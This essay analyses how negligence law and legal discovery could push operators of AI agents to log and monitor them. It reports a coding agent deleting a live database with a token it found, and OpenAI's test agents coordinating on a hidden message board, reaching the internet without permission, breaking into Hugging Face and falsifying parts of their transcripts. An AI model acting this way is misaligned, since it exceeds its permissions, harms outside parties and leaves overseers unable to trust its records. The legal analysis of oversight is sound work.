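# How civil liability and legal discovery could shape monitoring duties for AI agent operators

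## AI agents, their records and the course of a civil lawsuit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, with little human direction, by taking actions such as running commands or calling other software. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and buy things. When an agent does damage, the people who lose money may sue, and civil liability law determines who pays. Few statutes expressly require a business to record what its agents do or to watch them. A business that expects lawsuits may do both anyway, because a court will want to know what the agent did and whether anyone was watching it. It is still unclear how strong that pressure is, especially in the United States, where judges rather than legislators have made much of the law on accidents.

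An operator is an organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes (statutes often call it a "deployer"). A developer builds the model or the agent product, and is also an operator when it runs agents itself. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a layered market in which some companies supply language models and others build agent products on them. An operator may therefore use one company's agent, running on a second company's model, to change data on a third company's servers. Each of these organisations may hold part of the record.

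### One run of an agent

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's basic cycle in the documentation for its agent software. The model receives an instruction, standing instructions (the "system prompt"), a list of the tools it may use and the conversation so far. It then generates text, a request to use a tool, or both. The agent software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, a user asks in one sentence for a fix to failing software tests. The agent runs the tests on the first turn and gets three failures. It reads two files on the second turn, edits one and reruns the tests on the third, and reports on the fourth that all the tests pass.

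Every step produces a message that the operator's software can save. The first message contains details of the session. Later messages contain each piece of the model's output, including tool requests, and the result from each tool. The last message contains the final text, the cost and a session number. The model may also generate reasoning before it acts, though a setting controls whether the operator receives that text. Operators can list tools that run without approval and tools that never run. They can also attach "hooks", small programs that run at fixed points, such as just before a tool call, and can record or block the call. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions. An operator who wants the full text can set a hook to archive it first.

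A log is whatever the operator or someone else stores of the agent's activity, and the usual defaults store little. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft common format for such records, recommends storing the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) going in and out. It makes storing the instructions and messages optional because they are likely to contain sensitive information. A firm that followed the defaults could tell a court how much text its agent had processed, but not what the text was.

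Even a detailed log may not show what authorised an agent's action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that engineers mostly keep these records for debugging, so a tool history may show that a message went out but not which user request authorised the recipient or which company policy allowed it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) criticises dashboards for a similar gap, since they display prompts and tool names but leave out approvals and the caller's identity. But a complete log can hold personal data and access credentials, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes it a valuable target for thieves.

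### Logging, monitoring, failure detection and response

People often use "monitoring" for four different activities. Logging is storing the record. Monitoring, in the narrow sense, is examining the agent's activity, by people or software, as it happens or soon after. Failure detection is noticing that the agent has gone wrong and alerting someone who can act. Response is what that person then does to stop the agent, repair the damage and notify anyone who suffered a loss.

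A retailer's refund agent might start paying some customers twice. If the retailer records every refund in a file that nobody opens, it has logging but no monitoring. If an employee reads a sample of the agent's conversations every day to check that they are polite, but never compares the payments, the retailer has monitoring that won't detect this failure. Software that spots the double payments doesn't amount to detection either if it emails its alerts to a mailbox nobody reads. If an alert reaches a manager on Friday night who can switch the agent off but leaves it running until Monday, the double payments continue all weekend, and the retailer has logging, monitoring and detection but no adequate response.

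The software company Elastic had no record of what its coding agents did, so its engineers wrote a short script that has since logged more than 13 million tool calls from over 1,100 machines. One query can now list the machines where an agent read a certain type of sensitive file last week, but a person or program still has to run it.

Most of this work falls to operators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build logging tools, and deployers to configure them and use monitoring and alerts based on the logs to help them respond to incidents. The legal theories similarly distinguish logging from supervision, since a claim of negligence (failing to take reasonable care) can rest on an operator's failure to supervise even if its logs are perfect.

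### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it encountered a credential mismatch, then found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, a single command that deleted the storage volume in nine seconds, apparently along with its backups. Railway did not require confirmation. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were.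 PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the data, and Crane contacted lawyers.

Railway's version differs from Crane's on some points that would matter to a court. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system honoured the request as it would any other. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and easily produced one with access to the whole account. The backups had also survived, although the deletion made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes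 company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and Railway's chief executive said that his team had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

PocketOS, the operator, detected the failure quickly. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but full recovery took until Sunday. Better monitoring might have shortened the outage, but it probably would not have prevented it, because no one watching a screen could have been expected to stop a nine-second deletion. A check that ran before the command, or a delay at Railway's end, could have stopped it.

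Suppose someone now wants to establish what happened. The evidence sits in several hands.

| Question | Record that would help | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| What were the agent's instructions? | Prompts and project rules; Cursor's system prompt | PocketOS; Cursor |
| What did the agent read and write before the command? | Session transcript | PocketOS, if it survived on the machine |
| Did a person approve the command? | A record of approvals, if anyone had set one up | PocketOS |
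| What text did the model process? | Stored requests to the model, if any | Anthropic |
| Which token sent the command, and what could it do? | Audit log and token settings | Railway |
| Could anyone recover the data? | Backup records | Railway |

The transcript is the most important record, but it could easily be lost. In *Chat history gone after PC restart*, a thread on Cursor's support forum about a February 2026 version, an apparent staff member explained that transcripts are stored on the user's machine, that Cursor has no copy, and that a badly timed reboot can erase them. A user found, in *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor*, that the files recorded each tool's inputs but not its outputs. If PocketOS's transcript was like that, it would contain the delete command but not the contents of the file where the agent found the token. In *Platform-level audit trail for agent tool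 call proposals and user approval decisions*, another user asked Cursor for an exportable record of approvals because the product had none.

PocketOS also could not count on its suppliers to fill the gaps. According to the May 2026 version of Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, Cursor's audit log was for Enterprise customers and left out the agent's responses and code. Cursor recommended that customers use hooks to capture prompts and code themselves. The log still excluded prompts and agent output in late 2026. A forum reply in *Retention of cloud agent sessions* adds that, in Cursor's Privacy Mode, agreements with Anthropic and other model developers prevent them from storing prompts. Cursor does store transcripts for agents that run on its own cloud machines, so an operator's choice of where to run an agent can change who holds the record, even if the operator made that choice for other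 reasons.

Railway's *Audit Logs* lists three types of actor: a user, Railway's staff and Railway's automated system. It has no type for an agent, so a deletion an agent made with a customer's token would presumably appear as the customer's own act. Railway keeps log entries for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on the next plan up and 18 months for enterprise customers.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed and had not verified. This "confession", which many readers took as the explanation, is weaker evidence than it looks because the model generated it after the event, in reply to an angry question. A transcript from the seconds before the command would be better evidence because it could confirm or contradict that account.

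### From complaint to settlement

If one of the rental firms had sued PocketOS in a US court, the case would have opened with a complaint, a document in which the plaintiff (the party suing) sets out the facts it alleges and its legal claims. At that point the firm would have known little beyond the loss of its bookings and what Crane had posted about it on X, and it would not have seen any logs.

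PocketOS could answer with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint fails even if every fact in it is true. The judge doesn't weigh evidence at this stage. In federal court, the plaintiff has to allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is hard when the defendant holds all the details. A plaintiff who defeats the motion still has to prove the case. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of human resources software, in which a court let claims go ahead on the theory that Workday's AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The court had not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

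The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence and make witnesses testify under oath. The rental firm could demand PocketOS's transcripts, agent settings and internal messages about the deletion. It could also subpoena records from Cursor and Railway, although neither is a party to the case. Both sides must keep relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a founder who is calling lawyers probably expects one. The motion to dismiss matters so much because a defendant that loses it has to open its logs and pay lawyers to search them, which it might never have to do if it won. Federal discovery does not stop automatically while the motion is pending, but judges often pause it.

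After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter and the law favours the side asking. A good log can end the case at this stage, in favour of either side. If the judge doesn't grant summary judgment, the case goes to trial, where a jury or a judge settles the disputed facts.

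Few cases get that far. The parties can settle at any stage, and most cases that survive the early motions end that way, because a trial is expensive for both sides. Suppose the rental firm claims $500,000 and both sides give it a 40% chance of winning, so the claim is worth $200,000 on average. Each side would spend another $100,000 to reach a verdict. The rental firm can then expect to net $100,000 from a trial, and PocketOS can expect to lose $300,000. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. Talks tend to fail when the parties disagree about the odds. If the rental firm thinks its chance is 90% and PocketOS thinks it's 10%, the firm will want at least $350,000 and PocketOS will offer no more than $150,000. Discovery often closes that gap, because both sides can then read the same transcript.

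### De facto requirements

Settlements create no binding precedent, and many are confidential, but businesses still learn from them what to do. A de facto legal requirement is a practice that no statute requires but whose omission predictably costs money in court. For example, staff at many American supermarkets sign a sheet each time they check the floor for spills, though generally no statute requires it. They do it because a customer who slips will ask when someone last checked, and a store with no sheet has a hard time answering.

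Monitoring becomes a requirement in practice when operators in general, along with their lawyers and insurers, expect that failing to monitor an agent will cost them money and budget for it. One large settlement doesn't establish that expectation, since it may reflect bad luck or poor legal representation. Voluntary guidance such as the Singapore Consensus doesn't establish it alone either, because an operator can ignore the guidance without owing anyone damages. But guidance can help form the habits against which courts later judge all operators. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, cautions that conduct which passes as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer. An operator deciding this year what to log may therefore have to defend that choice under later standards.

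## Negligence: when failing to monitor an agent is a breach of duty

An injured outsider would most likely sue an operator for negligence. The plaintiff has to prove that the operator owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm. The California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill on AI lawsuits applied these elements to AI and concluded that developers and users are liable if their oversight or deployment of a system falls below a reasonable standard. "Oversight" is broad enough to include monitoring, but many claims about monitoring failures would not satisfy all four elements.

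Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence suits such failures better than product liability, the branch of law that makes sellers pay for defective goods. In a typical California design-defect case, jurors weigh the risks of a product's design against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. That makes little sense if the product worked as designed and the company's employees ignored its warnings. If a developer's software flags suspicious use for human reviewers, how much review is reasonable depends on how good the flagging is, so a jury needs to judge the two together. It can do that in a negligence case because it decides how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Ramakrishnan writes about developers, but the argument is stronger for operators, who often haven't designed or sold anything.

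### Duty

A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds no special duty for organisations that deploy AI. The duty comes from an existing relationship, such as a doctor's with patients or a driver's with other people on the road. There is also a general duty to take reasonable care when one's conduct could physically injure others. Using an agent does not raise the standard, so a doctor owes patients the same care with or without an AI tool.

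A monitoring claim therefore has to start by identifying who suffered the loss. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion were paying customers, which helps their case, although judges often refuse to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss. The travellers waiting at the rental counters may have had no dealings with PocketOS at all.

The best-known case of an operator being held liable for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that it was possible to buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and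 the airline refused a partial refund. It argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

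The case gives limited guidance on monitoring. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he didn't say how much testing or checking would have been enough. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The decision also doesn't bind American courts. But it does show that a plaintiff may need little evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer, and the decision mentions no evidence from the airline about how it checked the chatbot's answers.

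American courts already require employers to supervise human workers in some circumstances. Ramakrishnan cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known about the risk because of the employee's past behaviour. An operator whose agent has already misbehaved is in a similar position. If warnings about its behaviour went to a mailbox nobody read, a plaintiff will argue that the operator should have known about the risk.

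### Foreseeability and the novel failure

An operator sued for negligence will most naturally argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how that argument works in US courts. Foreseeability can matter when a judge decides whether the defendant had a duty, and when a jury decides whether the defendant breached it and whether the breach was a "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning a cause connected closely enough to the injury to justify holding the defendant liable.

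States differ most on duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, and Oregon courts effectively presume foreseeability. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

Abungu gives the example of a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the agent's developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the error, because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Abungu would have the judge consider only whether someone suffered a personal injury through the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour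 that conflicts with what people intended). If so, the developer has a duty, and the jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care. He argues that developers chose opaque, autonomous designs because they perform better, so they should not escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability that came with that choice.

The proposal covers only personal injury suits against developers, so it would not help a rental firm that lost its bookings. Extending it to operators would take a further argument, since they did not choose how the model works. However, an operator's decision to let the model act without supervision seems fairly similar to a developer's design choices.

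Existing law already favours plaintiffs on breach. Abungu borrows legal scholar Jonathan Cardi's example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Herbosch applies the same principle to operators, who need only have been able to foresee the category of harm. He thinks this is usually easy because AI systems do specific tasks that go wrong in recognisable ways, but concedes it may become harder as agents grow more autonomous. A coding agent that can use any credential it finds already fits his description poorly.

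Novelty is a better defence on proximate cause. Courts generally require the injury to be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", but a plaintiff can still lose if the harm came about through a sufficiently unexpected chain of events. The outcome then depends a lot on how the parties describe what happened. Hardly anyone would have predicted that PocketOS's agent would respond to a credential mismatch by taking a token from an unrelated file and deleting a storage volume, but it is much easier to predict that a coding agent with access to credentials might destroy data. Lawyers in the suits over the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents will probably argue about descriptions in the same way.

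For a monitoring claim, the most useful description is probably somewhere in between. The possibility that an agent might run destructive commands points to a particular check, while the possibility that it might do something wrong is foreseeable to everyone but too general to show an operator what to watch for. The novelty defence is also awkward for any operator that left its agent unwatched, because being unable to predict what an agent will do would be a reason to watch it more closely.

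### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California bars a cruder version of the argument, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, Section 1714.46 denies this defense to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, which includes operators because they use the AI. The section began as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

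The section still allows a defendant to present evidence on causation and foreseeability, raise any other affirmative defence (a reason it should not pay even if the plaintiff's facts are true), and show that other people or companies share the fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

If California law governed a suit against PocketOS, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable business would have foreseen the deletion, that monitoring could not have stopped a nine-second command, and that Cursor and Railway were partly to blame. Some defendants will presumably present the banned argument as a permitted one, since "the agent acted unpredictably" sounds much like "the harm was unforeseeable", and courts will have to separate the two. The statute doesn't create a duty to monitor or make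 breach easier to prove. But because the operator can't blame the agent, it has to address its own conduct, including how it supervised the agent.

### Breach and the Learned Hand test

According to Herbosch, a careful operator has to choose an agent suitable for the job and then supervise it diligently. He uses a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to work out how much supervision is enough. In that case, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo even though nearby boats had pumps that could have saved it. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during the working day.

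Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when B is less than P multiplied by L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's burden and the expected loss it prevents.

A hypothetical operator's agent has four harmful runs a year, each of which costs other people $150,000, so the expected loss is $600,000 a year. The operator is considering three precautions.

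| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented | Must the operator take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor that stops 60% of harmful runs | $180,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
| A second layer that raises this to 75% | $150,000 | $90,000 | No |
| A log that nobody reads | $20,000 | $0 | No |

The second layer has to be justified by the additional harm it prevents. It costs $150,000 a year and prevents only $90,000 of additional harm. It would become a requirement if each harmful run cost more than $250,000, because it would then prevent more than $150,000 of harm a year. A plaintiff might combine it with the first monitor and point out that $330,000 of monitoring would prevent $450,000 of harm, but that is true only because the first monitor prevents much more harm than it costs.

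The log prevents no harm by itself, so the Hand test alone does not require it. But the monitor may need the log to work, in which case the log is part of the monitor's cost. Together they cost $200,000 and prevent $360,000 of harm, so the operator has to keep the log. A log can also show how often the agent goes wrong. Without one, the operator may be unable to estimate P, the probability of harm.

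Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and they are supposed to judge by what the operator knew or should have known at the time. The inputs are also easy to dispute. A monitor's burden includes the time employees spend on false alarms, and Herbosch notes that too many of them can make a system impractical. Some scholars reject the approach for physical injuries. Abungu cites the legal theorist Gregory Keating, who thinks people should prevent physical harm as far as reasonably possible, even beyond the point that a cost-benefit analysis would justify. On that view, a hospital might have to pay for the second layer.

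Monitoring may also be the wrong precaution. PocketOS's agent acted too fast for anyone to stop it, so paying someone to watch it would have had almost no expected benefit. A token that could not delete live data would have cost little and prevented the loss. A plaintiff who alleges only a failure to monitor in a case like that has probably alleged the wrong breach.

Sometimes reasonable care means not running the agent at all. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence covers a defendant's precautions but not its decision to engage in a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that courts can find it negligent to do something that nobody can do safely enough. He quotes the British judge Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 case that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.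 An operator might similarly be negligent if it gives an agent the power to do serious damage faster than anyone could intervene.

### Custom and The T.J. Hooper

What an industry usually does is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can require more. Operators can therefore be liable even if they monitored their agents as much as everyone else did, which many will argue in their defense. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) involved two tugs that were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the tugs to take shelter, but neither had a working receiver. Most tug companies didn't supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

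Custom can help plaintiffs too. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which Abungu cites on this point, a New York tenant was badly hurt by a shower door made of ordinary glass. He had evidence that landlords commonly installed shatterproof glass. New York's highest court said a jury could consider the custom but still had to decide whether it was reasonable to expect this landlord to follow it.

A court looking for a monitoring custom among companies that run agents in 2026 would find that practices vary. Elastic records its coding agents' tool calls. According to Ramakrishnan, several AI developers now have safeguards that look for signs of mental distress in users' conversations. But a firm that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults doesn't store what its agents read and wrote, and outside testers have found gaps in monitoring even at leading AI companies.

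That is probably too mixed for either side to rely on. A plaintiff would do better with the argument that worked against the tugs, that the device was cheap and available. Elastic's engineers needed only a short script to start recording tool calls, so a large operator will struggle to argue that it couldn't keep logs. Checking the records costs more, and one company's script is little evidence of whether a small business could afford to do that.

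### Causation and damage

The plaintiff must also show that proper monitoring would probably have prevented the loss. Suppose the invented operator never bought the $180,000 monitor, and a customer lost $150,000 in one harmful run. The monitor stops 60% of such runs, so it would probably have stopped this one. That is enough in a civil case, although judges are often reluctant to accept a statistic alone as proof.

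Now suppose the monitor stops only 40% of harmful runs. It would still prevent $240,000 of harm for $180,000, so the operator is negligent for not having it. But the monitor would probably have missed this particular run, so the customer loses. If courts relied on statistics alone, the operator could breach its duty every year without ever paying damages. Herbosch compares AI's causation problems to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Some states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival, but courts have mostly confined that rule to medicine.

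Details of the run can settle the matter. If the monitor detects duplicate payments and the customer lost money through one, the 40% average no longer matters. Those details may come from a log that nobody read. But the operator's failure to keep a log could not have caused the loss, because the agent would have done the same thing with the log running. Plaintiffs should therefore base their claims on the check that nobody made or the alert that nobody answered, and use logs as proof.

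Slow detection causes only the part of the loss that faster detection would have avoided. If PocketOS had not noticed the deletion until Monday, its customers might have lost extra days of bookings because of the delay, but the delay would not have caused the deletion.

Finally, there has to be damage, so an operator that leaves its agent unwatched is not liable in negligence if no harm results. Courts award damages most readily for bodily injury and damage to property. They are much more cautious about distress without physical injury and about purely financial loss, which is most of what an office agent can inflict on strangers. Moffatt recovered a financial loss because the airline had given false information to a customer who relied on it. Ramakrishnan wants US courts to go further and impose a new duty on developers to take care not to release agents that behave like fraudsters, even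 when the victim loses only money.

### Strict liability

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, but they are unlikely to apply it to most agents. Ramakrishnan points out that courts consider how common an activity is, and that the American Law Institute's current summary of the law excludes activities in common use altogether. He adds that courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. That distinction would not protect operators, who use agents, but an agent that issues refunds is far less dangerous than explosives.

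If strict liability did apply, the invented operator would still buy only the first monitor, as the Hand test requires. With no monitor, it would pay $600,000 a year in damages. With the first monitor, it would pay $180,000 for monitoring and $240,000 in damages, or $420,000 in total. With both layers, it would pay $330,000 for monitoring and $150,000 in damages, or $480,000. But it would now bear the remaining $240,000 of harm, which falls on the victims under negligence if the operator was careful. That would give it a reason to run the agent less often or look for better monitoring. However, it could no longer avoid liability by proving that it had monitored carefully.

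The incentives change when a company can't afford the damage it might do. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. The developer can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic programme to the advanced one would save it $25 million in expected losses but cost $40 million, so it wouldn't switch. Under negligence, the advanced programme might free it from liability, which would save it $50 million, more than the extra cost. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive is too weak, because that programme costs $190 million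 more than the basic one and saves at most $50 million. Neither rule gives a company much reason to prevent losses far larger than its assets.

### Vicarious liability

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some scholars would treat AI agents the same way. If an agent did something plainly wrongful during its task, the operator would be liable no matter how well it had monitored the agent, much as under strict liability.

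Ramakrishnan thinks this analogy fails. An agent sent to buy party supplies might defraud a stranger in an unrelated conversation, and that fraud would normally fall outside the scope of its "employment". Jurors would also have to decide whether the agent itself had been negligent, and it is unclear whether they should compare it with a person, another model or something else.

In his example most relevant to monitoring, a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon by pretending to be working on defences against it. Even if the model acted as carefully as a reasonable person would have, the developer may have been negligent because it had no monitoring that would have caught the user's suspicious pattern of requests. Vicarious liability alone would not make the developer liable in that case. It would also give developers a reason to work on the model's own judgement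 and neglect outside safeguards such as identity checks, even where those work better.

### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's proposal stays within negligence but makes breach easier to prove. Under his "malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who shows that an AI model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. He suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious legal wrong, such as a crime, if a person did it, or as conduct that violates a clear safety expectation.

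The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets jurors infer negligence from accidents that don't normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Ramakrishnan thinks AI plaintiffs need similar help because developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. Many of the outside experts who could testify used to work for the developers or depend on them for access.

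He proposes the doctrine for developers, and extending it to operators would be difficult. An agent that deletes a live database without permission has clearly malfunctioned, but that doesn't show whether the developer, the operator or the cloud company was careless. If a court did apply the doctrine to an operator, it would create a more direct incentive to monitor than any of the other rules. The operator would need to show the jury that it had been careful, and its best evidence would be records of working monitors and prompt responses. But Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage companies from investigating risks.

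### English law and federal pre-emption

English law also seems likely to rely on ordinary negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology. In a draft statement on liability for AI harms, it takes the view that AI has no legal personality, so an AI system can't be liable itself and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The people and companies that build and use AI can be liable under the usual principles of negligence.

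In the United States, negligence is mostly state law, which Congress can override, or "pre-empt." Whether a federal AI statute would block negligence claims depends heavily on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal boat safety act displacing any state "law or regulation" on certain subjects did not block ordinary injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices did block such claims.

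Attempts to override state AI laws have so far aimed mainly at state legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's moratorium on enforcing such laws. President Trump signed an executive order that December directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't abolish a negligence claim. In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and leave generally applicable laws in place. Such a statute would probably spare ordinary negligence claims against operators. Section 1714.46 would be more vulnerable because it applies only to AI.

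## The lawsuits over OpenAI's July 2026 agent attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was both the developer of the models and the operator of the agents. Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs all rely on California's Unfair Competition Law rather than claiming damages for negligence. That law lets a judge order a business to change how it operates. Such an order could create a monitoring duty more directly than a negligence verdict would, but only for the company that receives it.

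### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had monitoring software, and the software sent alerts. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant the board was |
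| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and decided not to stop the test |
| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of an internal software service | Staff found that the service had an intruder with administrator powers, took it offline and made fixes; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

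The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI did not notice. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored until July 20, while following up the previous day's alert. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

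OpenAI therefore had logs and some monitoring. Detection failed in late May because news of the sighting didn't reach the people who needed it. The June 27 alert did reach people who could have stopped the test, but the response failed. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but adds that it says this with the benefit of hindsight. A jury in a negligence case would have to judge the June decision by what the staff knew at the time.

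Another of OpenAI's findings might hurt it more. Its products include an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do, but OpenAI had left its usual product safeguards out of these tests to measure the models' full abilities. When it later ran the reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI already had a precaution that would have caught the attack. OpenAI could answer that someone would still have had to act on the flag, and its staff had already let one test continue after an alert.

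Investigators could reconstruct much of this because many records survived. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The researchers concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers in its own records, according to Fortune (2026).

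Even these records were missing a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was also far too much text for people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, an amount few plaintiffs could pay.

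### *People v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published account gives more credit to its own July 19 alert. If Bonta is right, OpenAI's monitoring might never have found the attack.

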